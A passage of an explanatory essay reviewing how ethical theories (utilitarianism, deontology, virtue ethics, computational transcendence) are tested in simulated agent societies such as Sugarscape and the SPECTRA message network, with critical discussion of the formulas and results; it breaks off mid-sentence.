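# Testing ethical theories in simulated agent societies before using them in cars and robots

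## What it means to test an ethical theory in a simulated society

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. It aims to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act on their own, as a driverless car or a robot in a care home has to. Designers usually start from a *normative theory*, a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Philosophers have argued over these theories for centuries without settling on one, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no agreement among engineers on which theory suits which kind of machine.

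To test an ethical theory in a simulated society, a researcher programs artificial agents to make decisions by that theory, lets them interact for hundreds or thousands of time steps, and then measures how many survived, how rich they became or how often they cheated each other. Some researchers hope these tests will show which theory is safe to build into machines that act among people. The researcher must first turn the theory into a program, which involves many of the hard decisions.

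### Three theories as instructions

Philosophers commonly sort normative theories into three families. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, explains them with the example of a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. Her action is right under all three families, but for different reasons.

For a utilitarian she acted well because she spared the man pain and humiliation, which outweighs the teenagers' amusement. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family in which only the results of an action count. As an instruction it is short: for each action open to you, work out how well off everyone affected would be, add it up, and take the action with the highest total. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* with the largest value of

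U(a) = Σ p(s | a) × [u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, p(s | a) is the chance of each outcome given the action, and uᵢ(s) is the well-being of person *i* in it. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, notes that a chess program already has the two necessary parts, a search through future positions and a function that scores them. Chess has fixed rules, however, and an agreed way of winning. A programmer of utilitarian agents must decide what *u* measures (survivors, health, happiness), and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a different measure can give a different answer. The programmer must also decide how far ahead to look, and whether one person's loss may simply cancel against another's gain.

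A deontologist approves of the woman because she did her duty to help people in distress. In deontology, or duty ethics, an action is right if it follows the moral rules, regardless of its consequences. An agent can apply this theory by ruling out the actions that a rule forbids and doing its job with those that remain. In the simplest version that Bench-Capon describes, the designer deletes the forbidden moves from the agent's map of possible moves. Such an agent cannot break a rule, even in an emergency that the designer failed to foresee. Someone still has to choose the rules, write in the exceptions and decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

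Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, offered a test for finding the rules, which is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, would program this test as a simulation within the simulation. The agent imagines a copy of its world in which everybody does the same thing, and refuses the act if that world turns out badly. As a standard for judging the imagined world, Lasquety-Reyes tentatively suggests that it should last and be balanced, for instance with every agent holding at least 1% of the wealth and none more than 10%. No society of more than a hundred agents could meet that standard, because the minimum shares would add up to more than 100%. The figures are only an illustration, but Kant supplies none, so anyone who wants to run his test on a computer will have to choose some.

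The virtue ethicist judges the woman's action good because it shows virtues of character, here benevolence and courage. Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to turn into code. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that builders have rarely tried, because nobody can tell from a few actions whether a machine or a person has a virtue, and it is unclear how to measure virtues or whom to copy. Proposals that count as virtue ethics also differ widely. Lasquety-Reyes would give an agent a justice score of, say, 70%, meaning a 70% chance of turning down each opportunity to cheat in a trade. Turning one down might raise the score to 72%, and praise from others might raise it to 75%. Bench-Capon would rank human needs in a fixed order, starting with the most basic, such as food, and build agents that never put a less basic need of their own above a more basic need of someone else.

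The theory that designers build an agent to follow is its *governing theory*, and the particular rule, formula or prompt that puts the theory into the agent is the *encoding*. A simulation tests only the encoding, so if virtuous agents do badly, the fault may lie with virtue ethics or with the way it was encoded. The programming method can also favour one theory over another. Many agents learn by trial and error from a *reward*, a number that training tries to increase. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that scoring the outcomes of actions in this way fits naturally with consequentialism. An engineer who encodes duties as rewards therefore treats them partly as consequences.

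### Many agents at once

An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow their own rules while the researcher observes the group. One execution from one random starting condition is a *run*. Chance can sway any single run, so researchers do many. They look for *emergent behaviour*, a group-level pattern that nobody wrote into any agent's rules. Lasquety-Reyes gives the classic case, which Thomas Schelling published in 1978. Agents of two colours start out mixed across a map. The map separates into blocks of one colour, even though the agents have no preference for segregation and prefer only not to be in an extreme minority among their neighbours.

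The group patterns that matter most in ethics come from *social dilemmas*, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The smallest is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a sheriff holds two suspects in separate cells and each can stay silent or confess. Philipps scores the results as follows in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), with a higher number for a shorter prison sentence.

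| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A confesses** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A scores one point more by confessing whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B stays silent and 1 instead of 0 if B confesses. B faces the same choice, so both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and confession "defection". Any game has this structure if a player's payoff is highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

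Suppose the same payoffs apply in a large population where a share *p* always cooperates, the rest always defect, and everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator averages 2p points a game. A defector averages 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is always one point more. Yet the average over the whole population is 1 + p, so it rises with every additional cooperator. Defection therefore does better when the researcher compares individual agents, but cooperation does better for the society as a whole, so the result depends heavily on the *outcome measure*, the quantity by which the researcher judges the society.

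### Why one machine is not enough

A designer who tests a single robot won't see the effects of many machines acting together. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, object that machine ethics assumes that one machine makes decisions about the people in front of it. But a home for the elderly may have several robots with different jobs, and cars from rival companies will have to share the road with each other and with pedestrians. Nallur and Collier argue that even if every machine acts morally by its own programming, the combined result may be unacceptable. They use the term "distributed morality", from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for good or harm that results from many local interactions, none of which need be morally significant on its own.

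They overstate the neglect a little. Nallur's own survey, a year later, compares ten implementations and lists four as accounting for multiple agents. But it lists only one of those four as evaluated in simulation, so there is still a gap in testing.

Some rules fail because everyone follows them. Bench-Capon illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent either works or plays. Workers store more food than they need, while players enjoy themselves, have no food in winter, and die unless a worker shares. One player among generous workers does little harm, so testing that agent alone would not reveal a problem. If every agent plays, nobody has food to share and the community dies out. Testing in a *uniform population*, in which every agent has the same governing theory, exposes this fault.

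Other rules work well when everyone follows them but fail in a *mixed population*, whose members follow different theories or include selfish and hostile agents. For example, the rule "Always feed the hungry" requires no giving when everyone works, because nobody goes hungry. If some agents are idle "grasshoppers", those who follow the rule give them their surplus every winter indefinitely, because the grasshoppers have no reason to change. Bench-Capon proposes tolerating a first offence, and perhaps a second, before refusing help. The paper cites earlier simulations in which norms collapsed when nobody punished violations.

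A mixed population also contains only the kinds of harmful agents that someone thought to include. Bench-Capon imagines a grasshopper that arrives with a gun. An ant whose model of the situation leaves out guns will be shot even if it reasons correctly from that model.

### Danielson's robots and "Evolving Ethics"

Setting strategies against each other goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and described the tournaments in 1984. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Unlike Axelrod, the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson had ethical theory in mind. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built programs called "moral robots" and entered them against amoral competitors in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

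Danielson wanted to know whether acting morally could benefit an agent in a single encounter, with no future dealings to protect, so he let the programs read each other's strategies before they moved. The philosopher David Gauthier had devised one of these strategies, the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with those who cooperate and defects against the rest. It did better than the plain maximizers. The reciprocal cooperator did better still in a varied population. It cooperates only when it must do so to win the other's cooperation, so it defects against unconditional cooperators and gets the full 3 points.

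Philipps reports that Gauthier called this a "moral monster". Danielson replied with an argument from evolution. Conditional cooperators allow unconditional cooperators to survive, and exploiters survive by preying on the unconditional ones, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the exploiters. Philipps takes the argument seriously but is repelled by its implication that, among real people, the policy would be to get rid of the weak so that the wicked have nobody to prey on. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond Danielson's work, because whether winning is the proper outcome measure is a moral question that a tournament cannot settle.

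According to Lasquety-Reyes, Danielson also concluded that artificial morality fits firms and machines better than people, because people cannot see each other's reasoning and their emotions are hard to predict. Two machines could in principle see each other's reasoning by exchanging their programs.

In *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy*, Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson (2001) of Monash University in Australia instead let agents evolve and then judged their actions by the effect on utility. They chose utilitarianism because, they argued, it offers a direct and computable measure. They found that suicide can persist under natural selection when it helps others survive. With Owen Woodberry, they extended the method in the book *Evolving Ethics* (2010), which Lasquety-Reyes regards as the first agent-based model of an ethical theory.

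The agents in *Evolving Ethics* move, eat, reproduce and pass on traits over thousands of simulated years, and a single variable, health, stands in for utility. The study compares total health across equal numbers of runs with and without a given kind of act. Rape came out as wrong in every condition, while abortion and suicide came out as defensible in some extreme conditions, chiefly when food ran short. Stocker adds in a review that the benefit of abortion was greatest where offspring needed heavy investment after birth.

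That last result depends heavily on its inputs. The programmers had set the direct cost to the victim at 70 units of health and the gain to the attacker at 5, and Lasquety-Reyes asks why they chose 70 and not 100 or 150. That ratio nearly determined the verdict before the first run. The findings about food shortage are more informative because they depend on how the population fared over generations. Sterner (2012), in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, also faulted the book for leaving out the extensive real-world evidence on the behaviours it modelled.

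The Monash researchers used utilitarianism to evaluate their agents, but the agents themselves were not utilitarians. Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020), in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, observe that earlier work had put ethics either into the agents' strategies or into the evaluation, and they built a model that does both. The difference matters when interpreting results, because utilitarian agents have an obvious advantage in a society that the researcher scores by total welfare.

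### From simulation to a physical machine

Researchers run such models for different purposes, and a result that serves one may be useless for another. The most modest purpose is to understand a theory, and realism matters little for this. Writing the theory as a program forces researchers to make choices that prose can leave vague, as with Kant's test. For this reason, Cardoso and Pereira's *Simulation as a Method of Ethics* treats the simulated world as a laboratory for philosophers.

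A more ambitious purpose is to compare theories and recommend one. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson, 2024) does this in Sugarscape, a grid world whose agents live by gathering resources, and offers the results to practitioners who must choose a decision model. A fair comparison requires encoding the theories about equally well and using an outcome measure with no hidden bias towards one of them.

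A simulation has to meet the highest standard when it serves to clear a design for the physical world, because it must then resemble the place where the machine will work. Checking that resemblance is called *validation*. Sterner points out that validation can mean checking that the model's structure corresponds to the real process, or only that its predictions are reliable. Someone must also accept the result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) leaves the choice of theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system before deployment, and assumes they will disagree.

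Simulation is one of several ways to test an ethical theory. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a machine's plans respect given principles, although Nallur cites a case in which verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days. Nallur gives simulation a limited role as a "first-level evaluation" before studies with people, which are expensive on a large scale.

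Nallur also set out a path from software agents to simulated robots and finally to real ones, to fix ethical "bugs" before deployment. Nallur modelled this path on the work of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Their program MedEthEx (2006) advised on medical dilemmas, such as whether a nurse should try again when a patient refuses an antibiotic, and learned its rules from training cases. EthEl (2007) was also software only. Its successor, GenEth, went into a robot for the care of the elderly, first a virtual one and then a physical one.

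The path is sensible engineering, but none of its stages tests a society of agents. Nallur's comparison lists the eldercare robot as dealing with one agent at a time, so a fault that appears only when many such robots meet could go undetected at every stage. Nurses could ignore MedEthEx's advice, but in traffic nobody reviews a car's decision before it affects other cars. Nallur and Collier had proposed a tournament that could fill this gap, in which agents play varied games and bargain their way to a shared code of conduct before anyone deploys them. In 2019 the tournament was still being built, and they had no results to report.

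## Bentham's utilitarianism in the Sugarscape simulation

A group around the computer scientist Nathaniel Kremer-Herman at Seattle University has compared governing theories on a large scale. In the main study, they concluded that societies of utilitarian agents do far better than societies of egoists or pure altruists. Related studies from 2024 and 2025 varied how selfish the agents were and how much they gained by killing each other, and tested whether a basic income could replace morality. All of these studies use Sugarscape.

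### The world of sugar and spice

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. The world is a grid whose edges join up, so an agent that walks off the western side reappears in the east. Each cell grows sugar, spice, both or neither, and what agents harvest slowly grows back to its original amount. Each agent has separate metabolisms for sugar and spice, which set how much of each it uses per time step, and it dies if it runs short of either. At each step, the agents take turns in random order to move to a cell within reach and collect what is there.

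In *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023), agents also trade sugar for spice, lend at interest and leave their wealth and debts to their heirs. Neighbours of the right age with enough in store can have children. Diseases pass between neighbours and can raise an agent's metabolism, shorten its sight or make it temporarily infertile.

Each agent also carries a string of ones and zeros that stands for its culture and determines its tribe. An agent that arrives next to others flips one of their digits at random, which sometimes converts them to its own tribe. Members of the same tribe cannot fight each other. According to Kremer-Herman and Milkowski's *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, an agent can kill a poorer member of another tribe. The attacker always wins and takes "loot", which is the victim's sugar and spice up to a fixed limit.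 When a greedy agent compares cells, it adds the loot to whatever grows on the victim's cell, so it treats killing as a kind of harvesting. Under the default rules, only the risk of retaliation discourages killing.

The Seattle group rewrote the model in Python and repeated 17 experiments from the book. Most results matched what Epstein and Axtell had reported. One exception was trade and lending, which raised the number of agents the land could support by 10% to 25% in the book but by only about 3% in the new version. In a disease experiment, the entire population died under two of 20 additional starting conditions, an outcome the book had not suggested. A society's survival in Sugarscape can evidently depend on details that seem to have nothing to do with ethics.

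### Bentham's calculus as a formula

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that one can calculate the moral worth of an action from the pleasures and pains it causes. He named seven things to consider: how strong a pleasure is (intensity), how long it lasts (duration), how likely it is (certainty), how soon it comes (propinquity), whether more pleasure will follow (fecundity), whether pain will follow (purity), and how many people it reaches (extent). He did not say how to combine them. Kremer-Herman and colleagues supply a formula for the happiness *h* that one agent gets from one action:

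h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)]

Here *c* is the certainty of the result and *p* its propinquity. They multiply everything else, so a doubtful or distant benefit counts for less. The extent, intensity and duration of the immediate result are *e*, *i* and *d*, and the same letters with an *f* are estimates for the future. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of the future terms. The team set it to 0.5, so future happiness counts half. Fecundity and purity have no symbols because the future terms are meant to cover them.

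In this formula, happiness means sugar and spice gained or lost, which the team acknowledges is only a fraction of what Bentham meant by pleasure. The formula also adds intensity to duration, although multiplying them would be at least as natural, since a pleasure that lasts twice as long at the same strength seems twice as large. Bentham's text doesn't settle the matter, so this is one of the choices left to the programmer, even though Bentham gets the credit or blame for the results.

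A utilitarian agent makes the move with the highest total *h* across all the agents it would affect, itself included.

### One formula, three theories

A single number turns this procedure into three different theories. The *selfishness factor*, *s*, is the weight an agent gives to its own happiness, and everyone else's gets the weight 1 − s:

utility of a move = s × (own h) + (1 − s) × (sum of everyone else's h).

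With s = 0.5, the agent is a utilitarian and counts all agents equally. With s = 1, it is an egoist and ignores everyone else. With s = 0, it is an extreme altruist and gives no weight to what happens to itself.

An invented case shows the difference. Ada can move to a rich cell that Ben needs, to a poor cell that nobody wants, or to a bare cell, which leaves a little more room for Cleo. Suppose the gain from the rich cell is certain and immediate (c = p = 1), both extents are 1, and for Ada i = 6, d = 2, i_f = 3 and d_f = 1. Her happiness is then (6 + 2) + 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 10. Suppose the same kind of sum gives the other values in the table.

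| Ada's move | Ada's h | Ben's h | Cleo's h | Altruist (s = 0) | Utilitarian (s = 0.5) | Egoist (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich cell | 10 | −7 | −1 | −8 | 1 | **10** |
| Poor cell | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1.5** | 3 |
| Bare cell | −4 | 0 | 2 | **2** | −1 | −4 |

Ada takes the rich cell if she is an egoist and the poor cell if she is a utilitarian. If she is an altruist, she goes hungry, even though she loses twice as much as Cleo gains. With these numbers, Ada chooses the poor cell for any *s* between about 0.22 and 0.53, so agents that give quite different weights to their own welfare can still act alike.

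The word "selfishness" can mislead, because the formula adds the neighbours together, so even an agent with s = 0.8 is fairly considerate in a crowd. It counts its own happiness four times as much as any one neighbour's, but if a move affects eight neighbours equally, their combined weight is 1.6 against its own 0.8.

### Which societies survived

Kremer-Herman and colleagues began each run with 250 agents at random positions, divided among three tribes, with 50 diseases among them. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, or at least 50 full lifetimes, since no agent lives longer than 100 steps. They used 500 random seeds and ran each one with separate societies of utilitarians, altruists, egoists and agents following Sugarscape's original greedy rule. The seed is the program's only source of chance, so any difference in outcome between societies with the same seed comes from the decision rule. These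 simulations take a lot of computing, and Kremer-Herman (2024), in *Thousands of Little Artificial Societies*, reported using 436,235 processor-core hours in a few months, or about 50 years on a single core.

More than half of the societies without utilitarians collapsed, while nearly all the utilitarian ones flourished. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024), in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, ran the same kind of society on 100 seeds, with these results:

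| Uniform population | Extinct | Survived, but no larger than at the start | Survived and grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists (s = 0) | 67 | 2 | 31 |
| Utilitarians (s = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Egoists (s = 1) | 62 | 2 | 36 |

The utilitarians clearly did better than the others, but it is less clear by how much. The main study puts their chance of survival at more than twice that of the others in one passage and more than three times in another. It puts their population first at more than three times as large, then at nearly six times. Longer runs made little difference, as nearly all the societies alive at step 5,000 were still alive when the team extended the runs to 50,000 steps.

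Most of the losses come in roughly the first 500 steps, which the team calls the "murderous period". Some agents start with no food in reach and members of other tribes close by, so killing a neighbour often brings more sugar and spice than moving to any free cell. Egoists kill until only a few agents are left, typically young and rich ones from a single tribe, who have nobody left to attack. If too few remain, the society dies out.

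Altruists instead cause their own deaths, preferring to starve or step within reach of an attacker if eating would leave a neighbour even slightly worse off. Kremer-Herman and Gupta point out that these deaths often benefit nobody.

I would hesitate to call this a finding about altruism, one might say, and the hesitation has a definite ground in the formula.

When a pure altruist's move affects nobody else, it scores every cell at zero, including the ones with food, so it has no reason to eat. A human altruist would eat to be able to help others tomorrow, but the formula has no separate term for the good an agent could do by staying alive. The collapse is therefore better evidence about this encoding than about concern for others.

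### Deaths, poverty and the outvoted

Utilitarian societies had slightly more deaths per head than the others after the early killing, and their average member was poorer. Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue convincingly that average wealth is higher in the other societies because only a few survivors share the land and the dead are not counted.

The death rate is odder, because utilitarian agents also lived the longest. In a population of steady size, the share that dies at each step is roughly one divided by the average lifespan, so longer lives should mean fewer deaths per head. One possible explanation is that extinct societies, which have no further deaths, lower the average for the other models. Kremer-Herman and Gupta left out deaths from old age and found that starvation and combat killed few agents at moderate levels of selfishness and many more at the extremes.

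The main study offers a less comfortable explanation. An agent that would die because of a move has a large negative *h*, but the move still goes ahead if the other agents gain enough to make the total positive. Some agents near the end of their lives also sacrifice themselves and pass on their wealth. The team calls this a democratic process, but a doomed agent has no rights and cannot veto the move, and its *h* is just one term in the sum. The team acknowledges that this is a central objection to Bentham's theory and replies that it wanted to test theories as they were originally proposed. Population, lifespan and total wealth don't capture the problem, because a society that efficiently sacrifices a few members will score well on all three.

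### Utilitarianism, or any regard for others?

The most informative experiment varied *s* in steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1, with every agent in a society sharing the same value. Kremer-Herman and Gupta report these results for 100 seeds at each value:

| Selfishness factor | Extinct | Survived and grew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.01–0.49 | 1.0–1.8% | 98.2–99.0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51–0.80 | 1.0–1.8% | 98.2–99.0% |
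| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 21.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 66.7% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 36% |

An agent with s = 0.01 counts a stranger's happiness 99 times as much as its own. Utilitarianism counts everyone equally, but societies of these agents did about as well as utilitarian ones, as did societies whose members counted themselves four times as much as anyone else. The utilitarian societies (s = 0.50) had no extinctions in 100 runs, but this may be luck. If their true risk of extinction were 1.3%, roughly the risk at neighboring values of s, 100 runs would produce no extinctions about one time in four. The 500-seed study found the same plateau, with limits at 5% and 85%.

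The decline above 0.80 fits the formula. The weight an agent gives itself relative to one neighbour is s/(1 − s), which is 4 at 0.80, 9 at 0.90, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. As s rises, the few agents nearby eventually can no longer outweigh the weight the agent gives itself.

These results support combining some regard for others with some regard for oneself, but they do not favour utilitarianism over the many other views that recommend the same thing. Even "regard for others" may be too specific. The team left combat switched on throughout these experiments, so egoists who obeyed a simple rule against killing might have done well too. Testing such egoists would have been more useful to a designer than testing another point on the scale. All three theories in the study judge actions by consequences, so virtue and duty were left out, although Lasquety-Reyes had already built a model of temperance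 in Sugarscape.

### Mixing utilitarians with egoists

Kremer-Herman and colleagues also mixed the two types, raising the share of utilitarians in the starting population from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, with the same 500 seeds. At about 40% utilitarians, population and total wealth began to shift from the egoist pattern towards the utilitarian one, and more than half the societies ended larger than they began. At 60%, about three quarters ended larger, and results varied much less from seed to seed.

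Kremer-Herman and Gupta thought it plausible that a society with a given average selfishness would fare differently from one in which every agent has exactly that value. Comparing these figures with the previous experiment suggests that they were right. A society of 40% utilitarians and 60% egoists has an average selfishness of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. When every agent had s = 0.8, about 99% of societies grew, but only a little over half of the mixed societies did. With 60% utilitarians, the average is 0.7, and about 99% of the uniform societies grew, compared with three quarters of the mixed ones. Selfishness evidently does far more damage when it is concentrated in some agents than when every agent is moderately selfish. This is probably the most useful result in the series for designers whose machines will interact with machines built by others.

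However, the measures describe whole societies, so they don't show whether the utilitarians in a mixed population prosper or only help the egoists prosper. A company would want to know this before deciding how to program its own agents.

### Basic income and conflict

Nobody can make every designer build cooperative agents, so *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman, 2025) tests whether the environment could supply the same benefits when every agent acts greedily. The study gave every agent a universal basic income (a fixed, unconditional amount of sugar and spice at each step) and ran each version on 200 seeds.

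Without payments, 69 of the 200 greedy societies died out. A payment of one unit each of sugar and spice reduced that to 2, the same number as for utilitarian societies without payments. More societies died out as the payments grew: 10 with two units of each, 56 with three, 78 with four and 83 with ten. No agent's basic metabolism was higher than four, so four units of each covered every healthy agent's needs. Hunger can hardly have caused most of the 78 extinctions at that level, which leaves combat, disease or a failure to reproduce.

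Kremer-Herman and Milkowski then increased the incentive for violence. They raised the maximum loot from 2 to 3 and the number of tribes from three to four, which gives each agent more potential victims. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income of 1 | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
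| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Raising the loot by one unit did much more harm than adding a tribe, and it removed most of the benefit of the payments. With four tribes and a loot of 2, combat in both kinds of greedy society killed nearly 17% of the population at each of the first 25 steps. Without births, that rate would leave only two or three of the 250 agents after those 25 steps. Utilitarian societies had about half as much combat in the same period.

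The basic income's one advantage in that setting was that societies receiving it grew larger on average than the utilitarian ones, even though the average counts extinct societies as zero. But members of the basic-income societies lived about 8% shorter lives and scored lower on a happiness index separate from the *h* that agents use to make decisions. The index combines conflict, family, health, friends and wealth. An agent loses a point for killing, and its score also falls when relatives die, so the index favours peaceful societies by design.

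The paper concludes that cooperation is necessary when agents are prone to conflict. That follows only if free sugar is the only alternative. Free sugar does not make killing less profitable, and the obvious alternative to cooperation would be an institution that punishes killers or confiscates what they take. The utilitarians also lived only among other utilitarians, although the project began from the premise that universal cooperation is unrealistic. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski leave for future work how many greedy, destructive agents a cooperative system can absorb.

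### Agents whose greed changes

In the experiments so far, an agent's selfishness stayed the same all its life. Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025) let it change in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*. At the end of each turn, an agent calculates how many steps it could survive on its stores. If that number has fallen since the last turn, its selfishness, *s*, rises by 0.01; otherwise, *s* falls by 0.01. The table again shows extinctions out of 200.

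| Starting point | Selfishness fixed | Selfishness changes |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist (0) | 83 | 61 |
| Utilitarian (0.5) | 0 | 13 |
| Egoist (1) | 89 | 26 |

The rule helped egoists a great deal and altruists somewhat, but it harmed utilitarians, whose selfishness dropped sharply during the murderous period. The fixed societies also did better here than in the 100-seed study, with 44.5% of egoist societies dying out rather than 62%. The two studies used different software releases, so the size of the gap between theories seems to depend partly on the version.

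Kremer-Herman and Jiang report that the egoists settled at an average selfishness of about 52%, close to the utilitarian 50%, and the altruists at about 25%. They take the first figure as a sign that adaptive agents find the best balance. But their averages count every extinct society as zero. Excluding the extinct societies, 26 of which were egoist, raises the averages to about 60% for the egoists and about 36% for the altruists. The two groups also ended far apart, which would be strange if the rule steered both towards a single best value.

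### What the researchers claim for real machines

Kremer-Herman and colleagues, who call their group the Digital Terraria Lab, aim to give developers in industry free, ready-made and "empirically validated" blueprints of algorithms based on popular ethical theories. They argue that developers should have to disclose the moral reasoning in their products. They do not claim that utilitarianism suits every application, and they say that success in Sugarscape is not truly a measure of success in the real world.

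In later papers, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski call for explicit ethical reasoning in all AI agents that make decisions for people or deal with them, with examples from shopping systems to weapons, and Kremer-Herman and Jiang suggest that devices on an energy grid could become less selfish when power is short. Kremer-Herman and Jiang also cite a passenger's account of driverless taxis that were too polite to get past an obstacle, as a case where a car should briefly become more assertive. They exclude contests such as the board game Go, where one side can gain only what the other loses.

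The validation behind these proposals checks one simulation against another, and the new Sugarscape reproduces most of the old one. No study in the series compares Sugarscape with traffic, a power grid or a battlefield. The group's favourite example is the driverless car. In their account, an egoist car always saves its passengers, an altruist car always saves the bystanders, and a simple utilitarian car saves the larger group. The selfishness factor would be the weight a car gives to the people inside it. Carmakers and regulators disagree about what that weight should be, and Sugarscape gives little help in choosing it, because almost any value from 0.01 to 0.80 worked about equally well there.

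## Four ethical theories compared in one message network

The Sugarscape studies left out duty and virtue. Four researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore built a testbed that can include both, called SPECTRA (Strategic Protocol Evaluation and Configuration Testbed for Responsible Autonomy). Chhabra, Sama and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Computational Models of Ethics for Autonomous Decision Making*. Its agents pass messages to each other, and each ethical theory has its own rule for when to help. The agents don't eat, fight or have children. They face only one kind of decision, so a reader can work out on paper what most of the rules will do, and this explains a good part of the results.

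### The cost of passing a message on

In SPECTRA, a sender that wants to reach a receiver two steps away in the network gives its message to a neighbour between them. This intermediary either forwards the message or drops it. If it forwards the message, it loses mc (message cost) and gains nothing. The sender gains mu (message utility) if the message is forwarded and loses the same amount if it is dropped.

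| Intermediary's choice | Effect on intermediary | Effect on sender |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | −mc | +mu |
| Drop | 0 | −mu |

The sender also pays mc to send the message, whatever happens to it afterwards.

*Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2022), by two of the four researchers, used mu = 10 and mc = 1 on an earlier version of the network. When each agent sends one message and handles one for another agent, these values give each agent 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 if everyone forwards. A lone dropper among forwarders gets 9, so an agent gains by dropping when the others forward. If everyone drops, each ends up with −11. This is a social dilemma like those in Danielson's tournaments, spread over a network.

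### The four decision rules

The utilitarian agent adds up the effects on everyone. Forwarding scores mu − mc and dropping scores −mu, so it forwards when

mu − mc > −mu, which rearranges to mc < 2mu.

The 2 appears because forwarding both secures the sender's gain and prevents its loss. With the values above, the agent compares 9 with −10. The costs and values stay fixed throughout a simulation, so the agent behaves identically to a one-line program that always forwards.

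The deontic agent starts with no rules. For a trial period it forwards a preset share of messages and watches how many of its own get through. It then moves its forwarding probability, fp, towards that share, which the researchers call the reach ratio, rr:

new fp = (1 − lr) × old fp + lr × rr.

The learning rate, lr, sets how quickly an agent changes its forwarding rate. If lr is 0.1 and an agent that forwards 80% of messages finds that only 50% of its own arrive, its new forwarding rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77%.

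The virtue agent has one virtue, reliability. It earns virtue points, vp, for forwarding and loses them for dropping, and it keeps them in a "bin" of limited size, bs. If its score so far is vs, forwarding is worth min(vp, bs − vs) − c and dropping is worth −vp. Here *c* is a running cost, mc + δ(nc − nu), which adds to the price of this message a small fraction δ of the agent's past costs (nc) minus its past gains (nu). The agent therefore forwards when

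c < vp + min(vp, bs − vs).

The intermediary accepts a cost of up to 2vp when its bin has room, but only up to vp when the bin is full. The researchers intend this limit to capture Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies at a mean between extremes, which they take to be always forwarding and always dropping. This reading is doubtful, because Aristotle's mean is the response that suits the circumstances. An intermediary that drops messages it could easily have delivered is simply less reliable than one that delivers them.

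The fourth agent follows computational transcendence, a theory that Deshmukh and Srinivasa devised themselves. A "transcended" agent counts other agents' payoffs as partly its own, much as a parent shares in a child's successes. The share depends on its transcendence level, γ, between 0 and 1, and on its "semantic distance" *d* from the other agent, a measure of how remote it takes that agent to be. The other's payoff gets the weight w = γ^d. With γ = 0.5, a neighbour at distance 1 counts for half and one at distance 2 for a quarter. The two options then score

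forward: (−c + w × mu) / (1 + w)
drop: −w × mu / (1 + w)

and the agent forwards when c < 2w × mu. If mu is 10 and *c* is 1, any *w* above 0.05 is enough, so even slight concern for the sender produces full cooperation. After each round the agent moves closer to neighbours that have brought it a large share of its gains and further from those that account for much of its costs.

### A wrong sign and a redundant step

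The score for dropping has a minus sign in the running text of the SPECTRA paper, in Deshmukh and Srinivasa's original model and in *Comparative Modeling of Ethical Constructs in Autonomous Decision Making*, a version of the study that the same four researchers released in January 2023. The algorithm printed in the later version has no minus sign, and it also leaves out the division by 1 + w. With that formula the agent forwards only if

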